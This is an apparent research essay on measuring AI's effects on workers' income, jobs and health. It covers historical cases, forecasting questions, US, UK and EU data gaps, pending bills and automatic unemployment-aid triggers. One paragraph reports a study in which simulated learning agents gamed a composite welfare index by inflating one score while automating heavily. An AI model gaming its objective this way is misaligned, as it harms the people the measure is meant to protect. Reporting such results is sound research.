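Death rates can show harm without a theory of welfare. Statisticians divide the deaths in a group by the number of people in it, and the result is hard to dispute if both counts are accurate. The group has to be narrow enough, though. Infant mortality, a common summary of a nation's health, fell in Russia in the 1990s while middle-aged men were dying in large numbers. Occupation matters too, because deaths among displaced workers may not show in a national rate that is falling for other reasons. Death rates also can't give early warning, because they rise only after people have died.

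Following displaced workers' earnings gives the best estimate of what a lost job costs, but it is the slowest measure. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did not publish their findings on the Pennsylvania layoffs of the early 1980s until 1993. Part of that delay is unavoidable because measuring a six-year loss takes at least six years. Earnings one year after a layoff would be available much sooner and would at least show whether the most recently displaced workers were doing worse than earlier groups.

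A faster way to find large personal losses is to count them. Hacker, Huber and colleagues (2014), in *The Economic Security Index*, count a person as suffering a major loss in year t if

Aₜ < ¾Aₜ₋₁,

where A is household income after inflation, minus medical bills and debt payments, and adjusted for the size of the household. They leave out people who are retiring and those with enough savings to cover the gap. The index is the share of the population that remains. They chose a quarter because it equals three months' income, and nearly half of Americans in a survey said they could last two months or less without hardship.

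The index was 14.3 percent in 1986 and above 20 percent in each year from 2008 to 2010, when it counted about 62 million people as insecure, according to CNNMoney's *More than 1 in 5 Americans are economically insecure* (2011). It counts each person once, rich or poor, so it lacks GDP's bias towards high incomes. But calculating it requires surveying the same households again a year later. An earlier chart by Hacker had real data only up to 2007 and used projections for the two years of the crash.

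The measure also misses gradual losses, which would have mattered in Lancashire. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. At a steady rate, that was about 6 percent a year, so a weaver could have lost nearly three-fifths of his income without any year's fall counting as a major loss. Comparing each year with five years before would have counted his loss as major, because at that rate pay fell 27 percent over five years.

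Results also depend on what counts as security. Petrov and Romaguera-de-la-Cruz cite a study of household wealth in which Americans looked more secure than Italians because they had built up more financial assets. Asking people directly may better show whether they can eat and pay the rent. In the American Family Survey, 35 percent of Americans reported an economic crisis in their household in 2025, including half of those earning less than $40,000. Such reports became less common during the pandemic, probably because of emergency government payments, and then rose again. Output did not reflect that relief. Questions about missed meals or unpaid bills can still miss hardship, because ashamed people may deny it and evicted people are hard to find.

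None of these measures covers people who never got a first job. To track hiring, statisticians can divide the number of 22- to 25-year-olds hired into an occupation by the number already working in it, using monthly figures that payroll companies could supply. This rate would quickly show a drop in hiring like the one researchers have linked to AI, but not why firms had stopped hiring or whether the young people had found something better.

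### How the measures would have done in the past

The table applies the main measures to the historical cases. Many entries are judgements about figures that nobody compiled at the time. The table omits life evaluation because Gallup's daily poll began only in 2008, and hiring rates because they can't be tested on the older cases.

| Would it have shown the harm? | Hand spinners, 1770–1834 | English towns, 1838–50 | United States, 1929–33 | Russia, 1990–94 | Bengal, 1942–43 |
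|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output or food supply | No | No | Yes, in 1930 | Yes | Hardly |
| Median income | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Sen mean | At first, then masked | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Jones and Klenow's index | Partly, before 1800 | Only town by town | No, it might rise | Yes, strongly | Yes, but late |
| Deaths by age and place | No clear sign | Yes, from 1838 | No general rise | Yes, by 1993 | Yes, but late |
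| Share losing a quarter of real income | Yes, in some families | No | Yes, by 1931 | Yes, in 1992 | Yes, by November 1942 |
| Local reports of work or hunger | Yes, by 1834 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, by December 1942 |
| Records that existed | Travellers' surveys, parish accounts | Death registers, census | Death rates, wage indexes, no GDP | Death registers, household survey | Prices, farm wages, district reports |

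No measure in the table shows the harm in every case. The English towns are the hardest case for income measures, and only death rates for each town reveal the harm there. The spinners are the opposite case, since they lost their livelihoods without any clear rise in deaths. Detecting both kinds of harm requires at least one measure of income or work and one of mortality, each broken down finely enough to identify the people affected.

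The measures differ in timing as much as in coverage. In Bengal, wages measured in rice gave more than a year's warning. Total food per person gave hardly any, though Sen notes that governments often base famine policy on it. Americans had no GDP figures to consult when the Depression began because, as Blanchet and colleagues point out, the national accounts were developed in response to that crisis.

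Hacker and colleagues argue against combining the best rows into one index, because theory gives little guidance on the weights and a fixed list of risks goes out of date as new ones appear. A composite index can also offset some people's lost income with other people's longer lives, as the Depression shows.

An index can also fail when it becomes a target. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability into a composite index, so that a very low score on any one of them should sharply reduce the total. When Kandasamy had simulated learning agents maximise the index, they scored well with a great deal of automation and little redistribution, by raising the wellbeing score enough to make up for the rest. Kandasamy concluded that a minimum level of redistribution has to be a separate rule. By the same reasoning, any group that a government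 has promised not to abandon needs its own figure.

A survey may include too few people from a small group to produce reliable separate figures for it. One of 10,000 adults would include about 50 people from a trade that employs one in 200. In a year like 1986, about seven of them would suffer a major loss by Hacker's definition. If the rate rose to 20 percent, as it did nationally in the Great Recession, the number would be ten, and chance alone often produces a difference of three. Payroll and tax records largely avoid this problem because they cover nearly everybody, but they don't record who has stopped eating properly.

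## What AI forecasters and governments track, and what they could add

AI forecasters mostly make predictions about chips, test scores and world output. Few of their questions are about people's pay, jobs or health, partly because the statistics needed to settle them arrive late or don't exist. Governments have started to fill the gaps, mostly by asking employers and AI companies for more data.

### What forecasters predict now

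Computing power is fairly easy to count because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Compute is an incomplete guide even to what AI can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders' estimates were typically too high. Suppose a developer doubles its training compute in a year, while better methods cut the compute needed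 for a given result to a third. Its models improve as if compute had grown sixfold. Measured in log points, ln 3/ln 6, or 61 percent, of that growth comes from better methods, which chip counts don't measure. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by measuring performance on benchmarks. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 that month, five points above the previous best. That is about four months' progress at the average pace since 2024. But the index can't show whether a five-point gain would let insurers replace their claims clerks or would change nobody's job.

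A common threshold for the whole economy is growth of 30 percent a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used it to define "explosive growth" in world output, which would then double about every 2.6 years. It argues that a feedback loop sped up growth for 10,000 years, as new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when richer families had fewer children, and output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. If AI could replace researchers and workers, output could pay for more AI systems rather than support more people, and the loop might start again.

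Open Philanthropy concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. In a survey it cited, every expert gave a 90 percent chance that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until then. However, nobody had asked them about explosive growth or shown them the longer record.

We could infer little about most people's lives from an economy crossing the threshold. In a country where the poorer half receives 12 percent of income, total income could grow by 30 percent while that half lost all of its income, if the richer half's income grew by 48 percent.

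The Forecasting Research Institute asks about human work more directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a poll on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) said 2047. These dates depend on the last occupation in which AI passes that level, so translators could lose their livelihoods decades before judges do. Workers can also be harmed before machines outperform them, as handloom weavers were before 1820.

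### The case against GDP, and the case for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that GDP is a poor yardstick for AI. He wanted to predict the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI would cause both this and faster economic growth, but he accepted that either could come first, because they might require different AI abilities and follow after different delays. For example, an AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might guide a political faction but be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival governments might keep their best systems to themselves, or persuasive AI might ruin public debate before it raised output.

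Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, yet world output seemed to be on much the same path as in antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A critic replied that figures for single countries show more change. Britain's population grew by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output, and that his example supported his argument less than he had thought. Averaging was therefore part of the problem, and a breakdown by country can fix that. The delays are harder to fix, and they matter for jobs too, because a firm can stop hiring beginners years before AI raises national output.

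In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports that the Nobel-winning economist Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, yet could widen wealth inequality. Falling prices could help keep it out of the statistics. Suppose a chatbot does for $1 what a tax adviser used to do for $400, and the client spends the $399 saved on other things. Total spending stays the same, so GDP in current money shows neither the client's gain nor the adviser's $400 loss.

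Simple aggregates do have real advantages for forecasters. Officials publish them on known dates, and the long record shows how often large changes happen. Forecasts of them are also easy to score. A common method is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Christiano's prediction about doubling times can be scored this way, but a prediction that "many people will suffer" cannot.

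Aggregates are also hard to manipulate. GDP draws on so many tax returns, surveys and company accounts that no single firm can change it much, although a government can, as Stalin's did with grain harvest figures. But a developer can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, and a campaigner can pick the welfare index with the most alarming trend. Forecasting questions about people need to be as hard to manipulate as GDP.

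### Four questions about people

These sample questions use American data and could run alongside the existing forecasts:

| Population | Question | Source | Settle by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half of adults | Will their average real income, before taxes and benefits, be at least 3% lower in the last quarter of 2028 than two years earlier, while real GDP per head is higher? | Quarterly estimates by Blanchet, Saez and Zucman; national accounts | 30 June 2029 |
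| People aged 22 to 24 in finance, information and professional services | Will employers hire at least 15% fewer of them in 2028 than in 2026, relative to hires aged 35 to 44 in the same industries? | Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators | 31 December 2029 |
| Workers displaced in 2025–27 after at least three years in the job | Will fewer than 60% be in work in January 2028? | Official survey of displaced workers | 31 December 2028 |
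| People aged 25 to 54 in the areas with the largest share of office jobs, together holding a tenth of the population | Will their death rate rise by at least 5% between 2026 and 2029, relative to the rest of the country? | Death certificates; census population estimates | 31 December 2031 |

The question about the poorer half tests directly whether that group's income is falling while national income grows. If that half receives 12 percent of income, a 3 percent fall in its income lowers national growth by only 0.36 percentage points. The question uses income before benefits because government aid could otherwise mask lost earnings. A second version using income after taxes and benefits would show whether the aid had made up for the loss.

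Layoff figures miss young people who are never hired, so one question is about hires. Comparing young recruits with older ones in the same industries removes much of the effect of interest rates and recessions, but not all of it, because slumps tend to hit beginners hardest. A threshold of 5 percent would therefore be too low. The source records industries but not occupations, so the question has to use industries too.

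The displaced-worker question depends on a small sample. About two-thirds of such workers are back in work in ordinary times, compared with 49 percent in January 2010, after the financial crisis. If the survey finds 800 of them and two-thirds are working, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333/800) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points either way. A result of 65 percent could easily be chance, but one below 60 percent probably would not be. The question counts any job, however badly paid, so it is a test of severe harm only.

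Death rates will take the longest to show any harm, but they were the only measure that revealed it in English industrial towns. Forecasters should fix the list of areas at the start, so that nobody can later pick the places with the worst results. If 25,000 people in the chosen areas and age group die each year, chance would rarely move the rate by more than 2 percent between two years, but a local drug epidemic could move it by 5 percent.

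The four questions leave out whether AI is to blame, because people could argue about that for years after the data were in. To connect a question with AI, a forecaster can give two probabilities, one if the capability index stays on trend and one if it rises far above trend. Probabilities of 10 and 30 percent would mean the forecaster thinks harm is three times as likely in the second case.

A Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would give the National Science Foundation $6 million over five years to award prizes for accurate short-term forecasts about AI and the labour market, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).

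### What American statistics can't show

Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, went through the federal sources one by one. She concluded that they can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the American labour market. Each of the main ones lacks something:

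| Source | Published | Occupation | Follows a person for years | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey behind the unemployment rate | Monthly | Broad groups | No | No |
| Survey of job openings, hires and separations | Monthly | No | No | No |
| Occupational wage survey | Yearly, about 6 months late | Yes | No | No |
| Linked records of workers and employers | Quarterly, 4–6 months late | No | Yes | No |
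| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | No | No | Yes or no only |

The Census Bureau runs the last two sources in the table but doesn't link them, so researchers can't use them to check whether firms that adopt AI then hire fewer people. The yes-or-no question about AI use also puts a firm that lets staff try a chatbot in the same category as one that has automated its claims department. Data on weekly claims for unemployment insurance come out sooner than anything in the table, but many independent contractors can't file claims, and in some years most unemployed people don't. The data behind rankings of which jobs AI could do are also weak. Many rankings use an official database of job tasks that averages 71 observations per occupation, some from as long ago as 2006.

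At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, called for linking business surveys to data on hiring and wages, and for adding occupations to the wage records that employers already submit, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Beech notes that some states have begun to collect job titles and hours. Adding occupations to the wage records would probably help more than a new survey, because the records cover most employees and follow them from one job to the next.

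Asking employers why they dismissed people may not produce reliable answers. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and a year later no employer had cited AI in one. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. At least some of those cuts were probably in New York.

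Companies have reason to give investors and the state different answers, since investors may like to hear that a cut is part of an AI strategy, while admitting it to the state brings only trouble. Even an honest manager may not know whether AI caused a cut. If a firm installs AI, loses a big client and then dismisses fifty people, no single cause explains the dismissals. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the question of whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, thinks "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

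### What lawmakers have proposed

Congress has told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track job losses and gains from AI, in a directive attached to the 2026 budget. Nine senators followed up with a letter that spring, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes. The Labor Department has also announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analysis, but Beech still described it as a plan in August.

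The bills differ mainly in where their data would come from. The PREPARE Act would add questions to federal surveys and require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. The AI DATA Act would modernise existing surveys of hiring and turnover and strengthen their legal basis, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026). The AWARE Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile figures on AI adoption, as Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection* reports. The Workforce Transparency Act would seek data from AI companies on how people use their systems, but American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists this reporting as voluntary.

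New York's legislature has passed a wider requirement, the AI Labor Information Act. It would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still calling on the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

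| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (employers report AI layoffs) | Before Congress, 3 December 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Senate subcommittee hearing, 29 July 2026 |
| AI DATA Act | Referred to Senate committee, 10 June 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | In Senate committee, mid-2026 |
| AWARE Act | Through House committee, June 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed both houses; unsigned in late August 2026 |
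| Connecticut law on AI in layoff notices | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 (AI in layoff notices) | Signed September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |

California's law will also require a quarterly public summary of displacement caused by technology. The summary may have New York's problem, because its quality will depend on employers' answers.

### Britain, Brussels and the AI companies' records

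Britain has gone further than the United States in building an institution. The Treasury and the technology department jointly run the AI Economics Institute, and the economist Simon Johnson chairs it, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Johnson co-wrote the study of Ricardo and the handloom weavers discussed earlier. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) describes plans for dashboards that break down AI's effects by region, sector and demographic group. The institute's priority questions cover wages, jobs and the distribution of income, but not health or deaths.

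In November 2026 the MP Catherine Fookes asked how the government was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), mentioned an extra £23 million for the institute and several training schemes, but no measure of entry-level hiring.

The European Union has no such institute yet. In June 2026 two think tanks gathered economists, officials and campaigners in Brussels to rank the indicators it should follow. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, list the four that came out on top:

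- vacancies for junior staff
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that result from AI
- labour's share of GDP

Of these indicators, junior vacancies are the closest to people's lives. They could give an early warning, but they can also mislead because companies advertise some jobs they never intend to fill. One analysis that Beech cites put these "ghost jobs" at 18 to 22 percent of online listings in 2024. Labour's share of income is the weakest indicator of displacement, since it could have stayed at 60 percent while the hand spinners lost their livelihoods. None of the indicators tracks what happens to workers after they are displaced. The European Commission has committed to setting up an expert group on AI and jobs, whose tasks would include developing better early-warning tools.

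The workshop's participants also noted that evidence on AI use comes from firms' and workers' own reports. AI companies have much better records, but they benefit if people believe AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want a legal duty to give researchers access. Britain has so far relied on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising to "share insights" about AI use, which leaves the companies to decide what to share.

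Privacy is a serious obstacle, because records of what people type into a chatbot can reveal their illnesses and their employers' secrets. Publishing only totals protects this information but makes it impossible to see whether heavy use of AI in an office came before job losses there. Statistical agencies also withhold figures that would identify a single employer, so the numbers may be missing for a town where one insurer employs half the clerks, which is where losses would be most concentrated. Letting approved researchers link the records inside a secure facility and publish only the results would solve much of this problem. The PREPARE Act calls for advice on secure access to individual records.

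### Aid that starts automatically

Better data help displaced workers only if somebody acts on them. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the government send people money automatically as soon as unemployment starts to climb. Her rule first averages the unemployment rate u over three months,

ūₜ = (uₜ + uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)/3,

and then compares the result with the lowest such average in the previous twelve months,

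Sₜ = ūₜ − min(ūₜ₋₁, …, ūₜ₋₁₂).

The payments begin when S reaches 0.5 percentage points. If the lowest average was 4.0 percent and the last three months were 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6, the new average is 4.5, so S is 0.5 and the payments begin. Averaging keeps one odd month from triggering the rule, but false alarms still happen. S reached 0.53 in July 2024, partly because immigration had added people who were looking for work, and no recession followed.

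Some bills set their trigger at a level of unemployment instead of a rise. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026 with AI in mind. It would extend unemployment benefits from as much as 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Reaching that rate nationally would take about 7.4 million more unemployed people than there were that month. Such a high threshold will rarely give a false alarm, but it acts late. In the financial crisis, the national rate reached 8.5 percent in March 2009, roughly a year after Sahm's rule would have triggered.

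Both kinds of national trigger can miss the losses that a technological transition is likely to cause. Suppose an occupation that employs 818,000 Americans, or one worker in 200, disappears. If all of them look for new jobs and none finds one, unemployment rises from 4.14 to 4.62 percent, slightly too little to trigger Sahm's rule. If they all give up looking, it rises only to 4.16 percent. If unemployment jumps from 4 to 14 percent in a region with a hundredth of the country's workers, the national rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

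A slow rise in unemployment can also fail to trigger Sahm's rule. If the rate climbs by 0.04 points every month, S never exceeds 12 × 0.04 = 0.48, just below the 0.5 threshold. After five years, the rate would be 2.4 points higher and the rule would not have triggered any payments. A smooth increase in unemployment could therefore do more damage than a sudden one before any help arrived.

Local triggers would catch more of these losses. The American extended benefits program already uses state unemployment rates. But dividing the country into smaller groups produces more false alarms. Tracking eight occupational groups in each of 50 states means watching 400 series. If each has a 1 percent chance of a false signal in any month, officials will get four false alarms a month on average. Requiring two signals in a row would cut that to about one every two years if the errors were independent.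 Errors often persist from one month to the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

How many false alarms to accept depends on what mistakes cost. If M is the cost of missing a real loss and F the cost of paying out needlessly, it is worth acting when the probability p of a real loss satisfies

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If missing a loss is four times as bad as making a needless payment, the government should act once the estimated chance of a loss reaches 20 percent. It can also start with a cheap step, such as sending job advisers and a survey team, and release money only if they confirm the loss.

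Employers and governments would also have an incentive to manipulate local triggers. A large employer could time its layoffs around a deadline, and a state that wanted federal money could change how it classifies jobs. Both would be harder if the formula were set in advance and used payroll tax records, which employers have other reasons to fill in correctly.

Governments could also respond to each person's loss instead of relying on a regional or national trigger. With wage insurance, for example, someone who loses a $50,000 job and finds one at $40,000 might receive half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for a limited time. The American programme for workers displaced by imports offered a version of this to older workers, but officials first had to establish that trade had contributed to the job loss. Under a general scheme, officials would not need to decide whether AI was responsible,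 and workers could receive payments even if total employment was rising. Wage insurance would not help people who found no new job, or graduates who had never been hired.
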